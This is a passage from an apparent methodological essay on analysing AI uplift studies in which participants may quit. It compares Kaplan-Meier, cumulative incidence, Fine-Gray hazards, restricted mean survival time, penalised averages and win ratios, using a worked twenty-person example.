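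Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that researchers cannot tell whether the assumption holds from data that consist only of times and the reason each person stopped. Suppose each person has two potential times, one at which they would finish if they never quit and one at which they would quit if they never finished. The researcher sees only the earlier of the two. Whatever the true relationship between them, some model in which they are independent predicts exactly the same data.

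Suppose we model finishing and quitting as independent, using the rate of each observed at every moment among people still working. Each person gets a random finishing time and a separate random quitting time, and the attempt ends at whichever comes first. This model reproduces the data perfectly, even if everyone who quit was in fact hopelessly stuck. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence, and a larger sample doesn't help.

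Tsiatis also gave an example of how wrong the estimate can be. Applied to tasks, suppose the true hazard of finishing is 0.1 per hour if nobody can quit, so that 45% of people would still be unfinished after eight hours. Suppose people also quit at a rate of 0.2 per hour, and slower people tend to quit earlier. At one of the strengths of connection between finishing and quitting times that Tsiatis considered, an analyst who assumed the two were independent would estimate that only 24% would be unfinished at eight hours, and could not detect the error from the data.

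Kaplan and Meier wrote in 1958 that nobody can demonstrate dependence from these records alone, but that a researcher usually has, or can get, other information.

### Relaxing the assumption

The most useful information is whatever predicts both quitting and finishing. Kaplan and Meier suggested dividing people into groups within which quitting and finishing are closer to independent, estimating a curve for each group, and averaging the curves.

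In the twenty-person example, suppose again that a skills test divides each arm into five strong and five weak participants, and also that everyone who quit was weak. Without AI, no weak participant finished, so the weak group's curve stays at 1. Four of the five strong participants finished, so the strong group's curve falls to 0.2. The average of the two is 0.6, higher than the original 0.54, because the method now compares the two people who quit with other weak participants, none of whom finished. With AI, the same calculation gives 0.225 instead of 0.24. The estimated gap between the arms at eight hours therefore grows from 30 percentage points to 37.5.

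Inverse probability of censoring weighting extends this idea to many characteristics at once. The analyst models each person's chance of not having quit by a given time, using their background and anything recorded during the attempt, and weights each person still working at that time by one divided by that chance. Someone still working at hour five who had a 50% chance of lasting that long counts twice, once for themselves and once for a similar person who quit. This method gives a quitter's weight to the remaining people who most resemble them, whereas the ordinary Kaplan-Meier method shares it among everyone who remains.

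The weights can use information that changes during the task, such as how many tests a program passed at the last save. This matters because recent progress probably explains quitting better than age or education does. The method still fails if people quit for unrecorded reasons. It also fails if everyone of a certain kind quits, because then nobody remains to represent them.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which, despite Tsiatis's result, data that include background information fully determine how quitting and finishing are connected. These conditions apply only to particular families of models, in which background characteristics multiply the hazard or stretch the time scale. A researcher who relies on them replaces an untestable assumption about quitting with assumptions about the form of the model.

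The other reply is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the answer changes under different assumptions about the people who quit. Rummel's approach, one useful extreme, assumes that anyone who gave up would have needed at least as long as the slowest person who succeeded. In the twenty-person example, this leaves 60% unfinished at eight hours without AI and 30% with it. The opposite extreme assumes that everyone who quit was about to finish, which gives 40% and 20%.

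The assumptions can also differ between arms. In the case least favourable to AI, both people who quit without AI were about to finish, and the one who quit with AI would have been stuck until the limit. AI then reduces the share unfinished at eight hours by only 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30%. In the most favourable case, the reduction is 40 points. The share unfinished at eight hours is therefore lower with AI in every case, before allowing for chance.

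The constant-hazard speed-up is much less stable. Under the same two sets of assumptions, the 1.84 becomes 1.15 or 2.46, even though only three of the twenty people quit. An analyst could narrow this range by arguing that some cases are implausible, such as those where people who quit would have finished at a higher rate than those who stayed. If those who quit would have finished at half the rate of those who stayed in both arms, about 57% and 27% would be unfinished at eight hours, which is still a gap of 30 points.

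Researchers can also treat the same participants differently in different analyses. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues counted participants who left as not having succeeded when they compared success rates, and censored them when they compared times. Only the comparison of times needs the independence assumption, because it estimates what would have happened if nobody had left.

Peto and colleagues did not trust statistical corrections for patients lost to follow-up because a treatment is failing or has already worked. They advised researchers, "don't let it happen!" An uplift study cannot force people to continue, but it can pay them for time spent instead of only for success, record their progress at regular intervals, and ask those who quit why they did.

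## The view that not finishing is a result in itself

A person who gives up after two and a half hours does not finish the task. An analyst who censors her time is asking when she would have finished if she had been unable to give up. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020) says of the same practice in medicine that the analyst "pretends" the competing outcome, which here is giving up, isn't operating.

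Most people who use the results of uplift studies apply them to settings where some people will quit. An employer who buys an AI tool for a hundred staff wants to know how many of the hundred will get the job done, given that some will lose patience. A government worried about novices growing a virus wants to know how many would succeed, and a novice who gives up has not succeeded. On this view, quitting is one of the study's results, and researchers should report how many participants had finished, had quit and were still working at each point in time.

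Statisticians call this kind of data competing risks. A competing event makes the event of interest impossible. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) gives the example of a patient who dies of cancer and so can never die of heart disease. In an uplift study, quitting for good competes with finishing, but running out of time does not, because it only ends the observation.

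After eight hours, the twenty-person example looks like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 40% | 70% |
| Quit | 20% | 10% |
| Still working | 40% | 20% |

Each column adds up to 100% without any guesses about what the participants who quit would have done. The gap of 30 percentage points is an unbiased estimate of AI's effect on the share who finish, because it compares everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other. With ten people per arm, the estimate is very imprecise. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a 12-point decrease with AI to a 72-point increase.

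### Cumulative incidence

The cumulative incidence of finishing is the share of all participants who have finished by time t. Quitting has a cumulative incidence too. If researchers observe everyone until they finish, quit or reach the time limit, they can find both by counting.

Counting fails when people leave for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a broken internet connection. The standard tool is then the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published in 1978. It builds on the cause-specific hazard of finishing, the rate at which people who have neither finished nor quit are finishing at a given moment. If n people are working just before a completion time and d of them finish, the estimated hazard at that moment is d/n. The estimator multiplies this by W, the share of everyone still working just before, and adds up the results for all completion times up to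 t:

F(t) = sum of W × (d/n)

The sum for the arm without AI has four terms. The last column shows what each completion adds if the analyst censors the quitters instead, as in the Kaplan-Meier method.

| Hour | Hazard of finishing (d/n) | Share still working (W) | Adds to share finished | Adds if quitters are censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1125 |
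| 4 | 1/7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1125 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.135 |
| **Total** | | | **0.4** | **0.46** |

Here the estimator gives the same result as a simple count, four in ten. Now suppose that the person who left at 2.5 hours had lost their connection instead of quitting. The analyst can reasonably assume that this person would have done about as well as the people who stayed, so they censor that record and still count the departure at 4.5 hours as quitting. The estimates become 43.75% finished, 11.25% quit and 45% still working. The method still assumes independent censoring, but only for the person who lost their connection.

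### Why censoring quitters overstates completion

One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate gave 46% without AI and 76% with it, which is six points too high in both arms. It uses the same hazards as the Aalen-Johansen estimator, but Aalen-Johansen multiplies each hazard by the share of people still working. At five hours, half of the people without AI were still working, so the multiplier is 0.5. Kaplan-Meier uses 0.675 because it counts the two quitters as people who might yet finish.

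The same method applied to quitting, with finishers censored, suggests that 26% of people without AI would quit within eight hours. Adding the 46% estimated to finish gives a total of 72%, but only 60% actually finished or quit. Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, proves that the sum of the separate estimates is always too high once both kinds of event have occurred.

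Medical researchers often make this mistake, according to reviews that Espuny-Pujol cites. Austin and colleagues followed 16,237 Canadian patients who had been hospitalized with heart failure. The estimated share who died of cardiovascular causes within five years was 43.0% using one minus Kaplan-Meier and 36.8% using cumulative incidence.

The size of the error depends on when people quit as well as how many do. Espuny-Pujol adapts an example with 100 patients, which applies equally well to participants in an uplift study. Thirty finish, forty quit and thirty are still working at the end. If all forty quit before anyone finishes, one minus Kaplan-Meier is 50%, because half of the sixty who stayed went on to finish. If all forty quit after the last completion, it is 30%, which is correct. If these were the two arms of one trial, an analyst using one minus Kaplan-Meier would report a 20-point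 advantage for the tool whose users quit early, even though the same number of people finished in each arm. Two of the medical datasets that Espuny-Pujol examined had nearly the same proportion of competing events, about 40%, but the overstatement was 7.7 percentage points in one and 0.4 in the other.

In the twenty-person example, the gap is 30 points either way only because the error happens to be the same in both arms. Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (2026), in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, compared 156,245 Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein with similar people who had not. The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or cardiovascular death within ten years. Censoring deaths from other causes gave a risk of 30.7% for the patients with clots and 23.2% for the comparison group, a gap of 7.5 points. Cumulative incidence gave 23.5% and 20.2%, a gap of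 3.3 points. The patients with clots died of other causes at more than three times the rate of the comparison group, so censoring inflated their figure much more.

Unlike the Kaplan-Meier curves, the cumulative incidence curves in the twenty-person example never cross. The AI arm is ahead for the first five hours, level from hour five to hour six, and ahead again after that.

### Cause-specific and Fine-Gray hazards

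The hazard ratio of 1.75, calculated by censoring the quitters, is still correct as a ratio of cause-specific hazards. It compares the rates of finishing among people still working, which requires no assumption about what the quitters would have done. That assumption is needed only when someone uses the ratio to predict how many people would finish if nobody could quit.

Quitting has its own cause-specific hazard. In the example, two people quit in 53 hours of work without AI and one quit in 50.5 hours with it, so AI users quit at about half the rate. The share who finish depends on both hazards, so the hazard ratio for finishing cannot by itself show whether more people will finish. *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk* (Fine and Gray, 1999) proposed the subdistribution hazard, which corresponds directly to cumulative incidence. It is the rate of finishing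 among everyone who has not yet finished, including the people who have quit.

Keeping quitters in the denominator looks absurd, since they can't finish. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, set out to explain why it works. The Fine-Gray hazard equals the cause-specific hazard multiplied by the proportion of the unfinished who are still working. Just before five hours without AI, seven people hadn't finished and five of them were still working. The person who then finished was one of five by the cause-specific count and one of seven by the Fine-Gray count, and 1/5 × 5/7 is 1/7. Multiplying the Fine-Gray fractions together as in a Kaplan-Meier calculation gives

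9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.6

so 60% had not finished and 40% had, which is right.

If quitters stay in the denominators, the simple calculation that gave a hazard ratio of 1.75 gives about 1.96. The ratio is larger because fewer people quit with AI. The matching significance test is Gray's test (1988). *Gone with the Record* (2022) explains that this test compares cumulative incidence curves, whereas a log-rank test with the quitters censored compares cause-specific hazards. Under Gray's test, a difference as large as the one in the twenty-person example would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

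A researcher who wants to know whether AI makes people who keep working finish sooner should therefore look at the cause-specific hazard. The Fine-Gray hazard is for predicting how many people will finish, or how that number varies with their background. The two can lead to different conclusions. In the heart failure data, cancer patients had a lower incidence of cardiac death, with a Fine-Gray hazard ratio of 0.82, but the cause-specific hazard ratio was 0.96, which was not statistically different from 1. The incidence was lower because cancer raised the rate of death from other causes by 85%, leaving fewer people alive to die of heart disease.

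Paul Allison, writing for Statistical Horizons, a company that runs statistics courses, concludes that the Fine-Gray method is not valid for causal questions. He simulated 10,000 cases in which either of two events could happen first, and each event had its own cause. In the Fine-Gray model, the cause of one event appeared to lower the hazard of the other by about 19%, when the true effect was zero. The estimate from the cause-specific model was close to zero. When Allison added a hidden factor that influenced both events, both methods gave wrong estimates, and the Fine-Gray error was usually larger. In an uplift study, that hidden factor could be skill, since less skilled people probably finish later and quit sooner.

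Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) take a stricter view than Allison in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*. They argue that no hazard ratio, cause-specific or otherwise, can generally be interpreted as a causal effect, because the treatment also changes which participants are left to compare. The difference in cumulative incidence between the arms therefore seems a better main result for a randomised uplift study, with the two cause-specific hazards reported beside it to help explain the difference.

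### When AI only stops people quitting

AI can raise the share who finish without making anyone faster. Suppose that people who are still working finish at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour in both arms. Without AI they quit at a rate of 0.2 per hour. With AI they quit at only 0.05 per hour, perhaps because a chatbot is encouraging or makes the work less dull. If a is the rate of finishing and q the rate of quitting, the share who finish by time t is

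F(t) = a/(a + q) × (1 − e^(−(a + q)t))

After eight hours the results are:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 30% | 47% |
| Quit | 61% | 23% |
| Still working | 9% | 30% |
| Would finish if nobody could quit | 55% | 55% |
| Average time of finishers | 2.5 hours | 3.2 hours |

AI increases the number of finishers by more than half, but the cause-specific hazard ratio for finishing is 1, and a Kaplan-Meier analysis would show no effect. Comparing completion times only among finishers would make AI appear to slow people down, because some people who would have quit without it keep working and finish late.

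In the terms used by Young and colleagues, the total effect is the difference in the share who finish when people are free to quit, here about 16 points, and the direct effect is the difference if quitting were impossible, here zero. Which one to treat as the uplift depends on the question. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool should care about the total effect, since the job gets done even if the tool only kept the worker from giving up, while a researcher asking whether the tool contains useful technical knowledge should care about the direct effect.

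A tool can also raise the rate of finishing without changing the share of people who eventually finish. This would happen if it tripled the rates of both finishing and quitting, because people would then finish or quit three times as fast but in the same proportions.

*Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (Valtanen, Härkänen and colleagues, 2026) divides the total effect further by combining the finishing times from one arm with the quitting times from the other. In the twenty-person example, 40% of people finish without AI and 70% finish with it. If AI changed only how fast people finish, an estimated 64% would finish, compared with 44% if it changed only quitting. Most of the uplift here therefore comes from faster finishing.

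Unlike the total effect, these mixed estimates require assuming that finishing and quitting are independent among people with the same recorded background, which nobody can verify from the times alone. Valtanen and colleagues also discuss an alternative by Mats Stensrud and others, who imagine splitting a treatment into one component that affects only the event of interest and another that affects only the competing event. In AI studies, researchers could approximate this split by adding a third arm whose chatbot offers encouragement but no technical help. The split would be imperfect because good technical help also keeps people from giving up.

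### Objections to counting quitters as a result

People may quit a paid study for reasons that would not apply elsewhere. A participant who quits loses a small fee, while an employee who drops an assignment may have to explain it to a manager. Someone determined to build a weapon might continue for months. In the Copilot trial, pay fell the longer the task took, so slow programmers had little reason to go on.

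The share of people who finish does change with such incentives, and so does the gap between the arms. In the example with constant rates, suppose better pay halves the rate of quitting in both arms and changes nothing else. About 40% of people would then finish without AI and 51% with it, so the total effect would fall from 16 points to 11. With the same tool and task, a study with very generous pay might find almost no effect, while a study of unpaid volunteers might find a large one.

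Defenders of cumulative incidence can reply that every study result depends on its setting, and that nobody works in a setting where people never quit. Censoring the quitters doesn't remove the influence of pay, because pay also affects who stays to represent those who left. The objection is still a serious one when the people of concern would hardly ever quit. For them the direct effect is closer to what the study should measure, even though estimating it requires an untestable assumption. For most workplace tools the total effect is more useful, provided that the researchers describe the incentives and the reader considers whether they resemble those at work. A research team with enough participants could also randomly assign different pay schemes and measure how much the result changes.

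Competing events are also supposed to be final, as death is, but in a study lasting weeks, a participant who quits may start again a few days later. Whether an event competes can depend on the data the researchers collect. A presentation hosted by Stata, a maker of statistical software, gives the example of deaths among hospital patients. Researchers who have only hospital records can study only deaths in hospital, so being discharged rules out the event they are studying. If they also have national registers, they can include deaths at home, and discharge no longer rules out the event.

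The same is true of quitting. The person who quit at 2.5 hours without AI might return at six hours and finish at 7.5. If the researchers are still recording, they will report that half of that arm finished, however they classified the break. If they stopped recording that person at 2.5 hours, they will report 40%. The simplest remedy is to let people return and to keep recording until the time limit. Researchers who want to study the breaks themselves can use multi-state models, which Sørensen and colleagues mention as an extension. These models let people move back and forth between states such as working and paused. Either way, Austin and colleagues advise deciding what counts as a competing event before the analysis begins. In an uplift study, that means writing down beforehand how long an absence must be to count as quitting.

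"Quit" can also group participants who stopped for different reasons, such as being stuck, being bored, or thinking the work was already good enough. If researchers ask people why they stopped, the method can treat each reason as a separate competing event, but with one or two quitters per arm, the estimates would be of little use.

A more basic limitation is that the share who finish by a single deadline is a poor measure of speed. In the twenty-person example, the eight-hour figure of 70% would be the same whether all seven AI users had finished in the first hour or the last. Plotting the whole cumulative incidence curve shows the difference, but a single number that reflects both how many people finish and how soon requires some kind of average over everyone.

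## Restricted mean survival time and other averages over everyone

An average can include people who never finish if the clock stops at the time limit. A participant who finishes after three hours counts as three hours, and one who has not finished by the eight-hour limit counts as eight. The average of these capped times is the restricted mean survival time, or RMST:

RMST = average of min(T, τ)

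The restricted mean survival time also equals the area under the survival curve from 0 to τ. In the twenty-person example, everyone in the arm without AI is unfinished for the first two hours, which adds 2 hours to the average. Then 90% are unfinished for the third hour, 80% for the fourth, 70% for the fifth and 60% for the last three. The total is 2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 1.8, or 6.2 hours. The same sum for the AI arm is 5.4 hours.

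The statistician J. O. Irwin proposed the measure in 1949 for experiments on tumours in mice. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it for clinical trials because, unlike a single hazard ratio, it can be interpreted whatever the shape of the two curves. It is finite even if some people would never finish. Uno (2017), in *Vignette for survRM2 package*, points out that it can also be calculated when the median cannot be, because fewer than half the participants finish.

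Uno's software reports three comparisons between arms. The first is the difference in RMST, here 0.8 hours, and the second is the ratio, 5.4/6.2 or 0.87. The third is the ratio of the areas above the curves. Doctors call this area the restricted mean time lost, because in their trials it is the follow-up time that patients lose to death. In an uplift study it is a gain, the average time for which the job was already done. This was 1.8 of the eight hours without AI and 2.6 with AI, a ratio of 1.44. An analyst could therefore report either 13% less time unfinished or 44% more time finished, and a reader who sees only one of these percentages may misjudge the size of the effect.

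The time for which the job was done depends on how many people finish and how soon. If F is the share who finish within the limit and m is the finishers' average time, then

RMST = τ − F × (τ − m)

F is 0.4 without AI and 0.7 with it, while m is 3.5 without AI and 4.29 with it. Finishers took longer on average with AI, but more people finished, and in this example the increase in finishers has the larger effect. With only ten people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 hours less with AI to about 1.4 hours more.

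### Quitters still need a rule

The figures of 6.2 and 5.4 hours are the RMST version of cumulative incidence, because they count quitters as unfinished until the eight-hour limit. The person who gave up after 2.5 hours therefore contributes eight hours to the average.

An analyst who prefers to censor quitters can take the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve instead. Assuming independent censoring, that gives 5.98 hours without AI and 5.32 with it, a difference of 0.66 hours.

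The two versions can differ much more than this. In the earlier example with constant rates, AI reduced quitting but made nobody faster. If quitters count as unfinished, RMST over eight hours is 6.3 hours without AI and 5.8 with it. If the analyst censors them, it is 5.5 hours in both arms. Using RMST therefore does not settle whether to censor quitters or treat quitting as a result, and readers need to know which a paper did to interpret the RMST it reports.

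A third version measures only the time people spent working. Calkins, Canan and colleagues (2018) did something similar in *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting*. They followed 3,044 patients with HIV to see how soon they started treatment, and compared those who injected drugs with those who did not. Some patients died or left the clinic before starting treatment. The plain calculation counts these patients as untreated until the end of the five-year period, so they subtracted the time after death or departure. After this subtraction, the two groups spent about the same time untreated while alive and in care (difference 0.08 years, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.36).

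This subtraction works because the areas under the cumulative incidence curves add up, as *Cross-Sectoral Comparisons of Process Quality Indicators of Health Care Across Residential Regions* explains. In the twenty-person example, the average participant's eight hours divide like this:

| Average hours spent | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Still working | 5.3 | 5.05 |
| Finished | 1.8 | 2.6 |
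| Having quit | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Time spent working is useful for estimating a wage bill, but it is a bad measure of uplift by itself because it falls both when people finish sooner and when they give up sooner. In the constant-rate example, it rises from 3.0 to 4.7 hours with AI because people who would have quit keep going.

### What a gain of 0.8 hours means

In the twenty-person example, the average saving with AI was 0.8 hours, but nobody finished 0.8 hours sooner. Suppose that the four fastest finishers with AI are the always-finishers, as they were when a skills test identified them. Each took an hour less than their counterpart without AI, for a total saving of four hours. The other three finishers took 6, 7 and 7 hours. Without AI they would not have finished and would have been counted as taking eight hours each, so their savings are 2, 1 and 1 hours,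 which add another four. The remaining three people add nothing. The total saving is therefore eight hours, which averages 0.8 hours across the ten people.

Half of the gain therefore comes from faster work and half from people who finished only because they had AI. For the second group, the limit determines the savings of one or two hours. Someone who needed seven hours with AI might have needed thirty without it, or might never have finished, but would count as saving one hour either way. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) describes the same effect in the running times of computer programs, where capping counts an unfinished run as if it had finished exactly at the limit, although it would have taken longer.

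How the total splits between the two groups also depends on who the always-finishers are. If they were instead the four slowest finishers with AI, AI slowed them by ten hours in total, while the three people it enabled to finish took 1, 2 and 3 hours and saved eighteen. The net saving is again eight hours. Random assignment identifies this total without assuming who belongs to which type, which is an advantage over comparing finishers. But we can't tell from the total whether AI sped up anyone who could already do the task.

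It would be accurate to report that, over the first eight hours, people assigned to AI spent 0.8 hours less on average with the task unfinished. Uno also includes the time period when reporting the equivalent medical result. In a trial of a drug for liver disease, patients followed for ten years survived for an average of 7.15 of those years with the drug and 7.28 with a placebo.

### Choosing the time limit

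The difference in RMST depends on the time limit. In the twenty-person example, it is 0.3 hours at a four-hour limit (3.7 without AI and 3.4 with it), 0.4 at six, 0.5 at seven and 0.8 at eight, so more than a third of the eight-hour difference comes from the last hour. If the study had continued to twelve hours and nobody else had finished, the difference would have grown to 2 hours, because the gap between the curves would have added 0.3 hours for each extra hour.

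This lets researchers choose a favorable result. Royston and Parmar foresee "a temptation" to pick whichever limit gives the most significant result, and they want the limit for the main analysis fixed in advance. *Quantifying treatment differences in confirmatory trials under non-proportional hazards* (2019) recommends the same to reduce selection bias.

*Beyond Fixed Restriction Time* (Sun, Schaubel and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) proposes using the data to choose the time limit instead of fixing it in advance. A short limit can miss an effect that appears late, and a long one adds noise because errors in the survival curve accumulate as the area under it grows. The method selects the limit at which the difference between groups is largest relative to its standard error, then widens the confidence interval to account for the search. In the paper's example, a trial with 866 pancreatic cancer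 patients, the survival curves separated clearly for the first 18 months, but the log-rank test did not find enough evidence of a benefit. Choosing the limit this way may be useful when researchers cannot predict when a treatment will help.

If the limit is chosen from the data, nobody knows beforehand what the study will estimate. Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*, note that this makes the target itself random, and they prefer a predefined limit in trials meant to confirm an effect. This seems right for uplift studies too. The limit usually has a practical meaning, such as a working day or the length of a laboratory booking, and an estimate of the time saved within the first 6.7 hours would be hard to use if 6.7 was chosen only because it maximised a test statistic.

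Analysts can also accidentally let the time limit depend on the data. If the user doesn't set a limit, Uno's software takes the longest observed time in each arm and uses the shorter of the two. This is harmless when some people in both arms are still working at eight hours, but in other studies one person's departure could change the limit.

Rechecking the result at other limits is still worthwhile if the main limit stays fixed. *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026) repeated a simulated 12-month comparison at 9, 15, 18 and 24 months. In analyses that divided patients into small groups, the last patient in a group had often left before the longer limits, and the group's Kaplan-Meier curve was undefined after that. This happened in about 12% of simulated trials at 15 months and 75% at 24. An uplift study that censors quitters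 and divides its participants by skill could have the same problem with far fewer people.

### When almost nobody finishes

On a task so hard that few people finish even with AI, RMST is close to the time limit in both arms. Suppose that 5% of people finish an eight-hour task without AI and 10% finish with it, and that finishers take six hours on average in both arms. RMST is then 7.9 hours without AI and 7.8 hours with it, a difference of only six minutes, even though twice as many people finished with AI.

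Royston and Parmar regard this behaviour as a strength. They compare two cancer trials whose hazard ratios were about equally far from 1, in opposite directions. Over five years, the difference in RMST was about 3.5 months in one trial and one month in the other, because far fewer patients died in the second. They argue that a hazard ratio can look impressive when a treatment hardly changes how long people live. The argument also applies to an office tool that saves the average user six minutes a day. It is much less convincing for a study of whether novices can make something dangerous, where the concern is the extra 5% and the average novice's time matters little. The ratio of time finished would be 2 in this example, so it reflects the change, but it is very imprecise when few people finish.

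RMST can also be less sensitive than other methods when many people finish. Klinglmüller and colleagues simulated a wide range of treatment effects, including ones that start late, and found that tests based on the RMST difference had lower power in most cases. RMST did better in one of the hypothetical trials that Royston and Parmar planned from an ovarian cancer study, where the treatment worked best at the start and then faded. With one year of recruitment, that trial needed 324 patients if it compared RMST and 412 if it used the log-rank test. When the hazard ratio was constant, it needed 424 with RMST and 415 with the log-rank test. Early gains count for more in RMST because a gap that opens in the first hour can add area for the next seven. An AI tool that slows people down while they learn it and helps them near the end would therefore do poorly by this measure.

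### Penalised averages

Computer scientists have long had to score programs that sometimes fail to finish. A SAT solver, for example, looks for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. It answers in a second on some formulas but would run for years on others, so researchers stop it at a time limit. Organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition asked whether a solver's speed could make up for failing to solve one problem, and concluded that the answer probably depended on the user.

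Their field's usual compromise is the penalised average runtime, which counts each unfinished run as a fixed multiple of the time limit and averages all the runs. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a system for tuning programs automatically, uses this measure. The system's developers had also tried minimising the median, but the program timed out on a large minority of problems under the resulting settings. The SAT Competition has in recent years used a multiple of two with a limit of 5,000 seconds, according to *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025). A multiple of ten is common in research on choosing between algorithms.

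For the twenty-person example, with quitters counted as non-finishers, the results are:

| A non-finisher counts as | Without AI (hours) | With AI (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (RMST) | 6.2 | 5.4 | 1.15 |
| 16 hours (twice the limit) | 11.0 | 7.8 | 1.41 |
| 80 hours (ten times the limit) | 49.4 | 27.0 | 1.83 |

As the penalty grows, the ratio approaches 2, because six people failed without AI and three failed with it. With a large penalty, the average mostly counts failures. At a multiple of ten, the finishers' times contribute only 1.4 of the 49.4 hours without AI and 3 of the 27 hours with it, so the score reflects very little of their speed. A reader who sees "49.4 hours" may not realise that nobody worked for more than eight hours.

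Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, explain that ranking programs by their capped average runtime treats a solution as worth nothing. If someone pays for each hour of computing and earns a fixed amount, v, when the program solves the problem in time, this ranking is the same as setting v to zero. They call this ridiculous, since nobody would then run the program.

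Their formula also gives the penalties a meaning. If v is expressed in hours of work, counting a non-finisher as c times the limit is equivalent to

v = (c − 1) × τ

With an eight-hour limit, a multiple of two treats a finished job as worth eight hours of work, and a multiple of ten treats it as worth 72. If a finished job is worth v hours, the advantage of AI in the table is 0.8 + 0.3 × v hours, because the share who finish is 30 percentage points higher with AI. An employer could set v to the real value of the job instead of choosing an arbitrary multiple. If people who quit stop being paid, the employer could also replace the 0.8 with 0.25, the saving in hours worked.

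Capped averages are easier to justify when the deadline is uncertain. Graham and colleagues consider someone who only cares about having the answer in time but does not know when the deadline will come. If it is equally likely to come at any moment in the eight hours, the chance of having finished by then is the average number of hours left after finishing, counting zero for those who never finish, divided by eight. This chance is 22.5% without AI and 32.5% with it. RMST ranks the two arms the same way, so it is a sensible score for work that may be needed early, but a poor one when the deadline is fixed and finishing early has no value.

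Penalised scores can also fall when the limit is raised. In the AI arm, counting non-finishers at twice the limit gives an average of 8.1 hours if the study stops at 6.5 hours and 7.8 if it stops at eight, because two more people finish in the extra time and are no longer penalised. RMST can't fall this way, since a longer limit never reduces anyone's capped time. Penalised scores are not comparable between tasks either. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) reports that they vary drastically from one set of problems to another, and therefore rescales them against the best possible choice of algorithm and the best single algorithm.

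The choice of score affects rankings in practice. When Graham and colleagues rescored one track of the 2021 SAT Competition using several ways of valuing time, each produced a different top three. When they tuned a solver for one way of valuing time and judged it by another, it achieved only 63% of what was attainable in the worst case.

*IOHanalyzer* (2020), a tool for comparing optimisation programs, avoids an arbitrary penalty by estimating how long a program would take if it restarted after every failure until it succeeded. For people, this means handing the job to somebody new each time an attempt fails. The expected labour per finished job is 13.25 hours without AI and 7.21 with it, the same as in the constant-hazard model. This method does not require a constant hazard, but it does require that each new person starts from scratch and that the employer has an endless supply of similar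 people.

### Comparing people in pairs

Researchers can avoid assigning a time to non-finishers by using only the order in which people finish. The win ratio, which heart researchers introduced in 2012, compares every person in one arm with every person in the other. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) describes comparing each pair on a list of outcomes, starting with the most important. If one patient died first, the other wins. If neither died, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins. They tie if no outcome on the list separates them. An uplift study could put finishing first, then speed, and perhaps then the quality of the work.

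The twenty-person example has 100 pairs. If quitters count as non-finishers and only finishing and speed matter, the person with AI wins 52 pairs, the person without AI wins 27, and 21 are ties. The win ratio is 52/27, or 1.93, so in a random pair that isn't tied, the odds are 1.93 to 1 that the person with AI did better. It does not mean that AI users are 1.93 times as fast.

A win ratio doesn't measure the size of a win. Finishing one minute ahead counts the same as finishing six hours ahead, or as finishing when the other person failed. If the three slowest AI finishers had each taken 5.5 hours instead of 6, 7 and 7, the win ratio would still be 1.93, but RMST would fall from 5.4 hours to 5.05. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, make a related criticism, that a win on the least important outcome counts as much as a win on the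 most important one.

They also object that the ratio ignores ties, which matters most when few people finish. In one large heart failure trial that Pocock and colleagues reanalysed, the win ratio was 1.25, but 75.6% of pairs were ties and the treatment's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by only 1.9 percentage points. They recommend always reporting this gap, called the win difference, beside the ratio. The win odds instead counts each tie as half a win for each side. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* reports a trial in which 88% of pairs were ties, the win ratio was 1.40 and the win odds were 1.04. Pocock and colleagues advise against the win odds because they find it uninformative.

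If finishers in both arms were equally fast, the hard task that 5% finish without AI and 10% finish with it would have a win ratio of about 2.05, win odds of about 1.11 and a win difference of 5 percentage points. The win difference seems the most useful here because it equals the difference in the share who finish and does not make a rare success look common.

Analysts who use rankings must still decide how to count quitters. Pocock and colleagues compare each pair only over the time for which both patients were under observation. If an analyst treats a person who quit at 2.5 hours as unobserved from then on, that person ties with an opponent who finished at six hours instead of losing to them. In the twenty-person example, this changes the result to 44 wins, 26 losses and 30 ties, and the win ratio falls from 1.93 to 1.69.

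## The view that progress should be measured instead of completion

Suppose two people are still working when an eight-hour limit arrives. One has a nearly working program and is fixing its last error, and the other hasn't managed to install the software. A Kaplan-Meier curve, a cumulative incidence curve and an RMST all treat them identically, and a win ratio based on finishing and speed scores them as a tie. That loses little information when most people finish. In the biology laboratory trial, more than nine participants in ten did not complete the main sequence of tasks, so these measures would record nearly everyone the same way.

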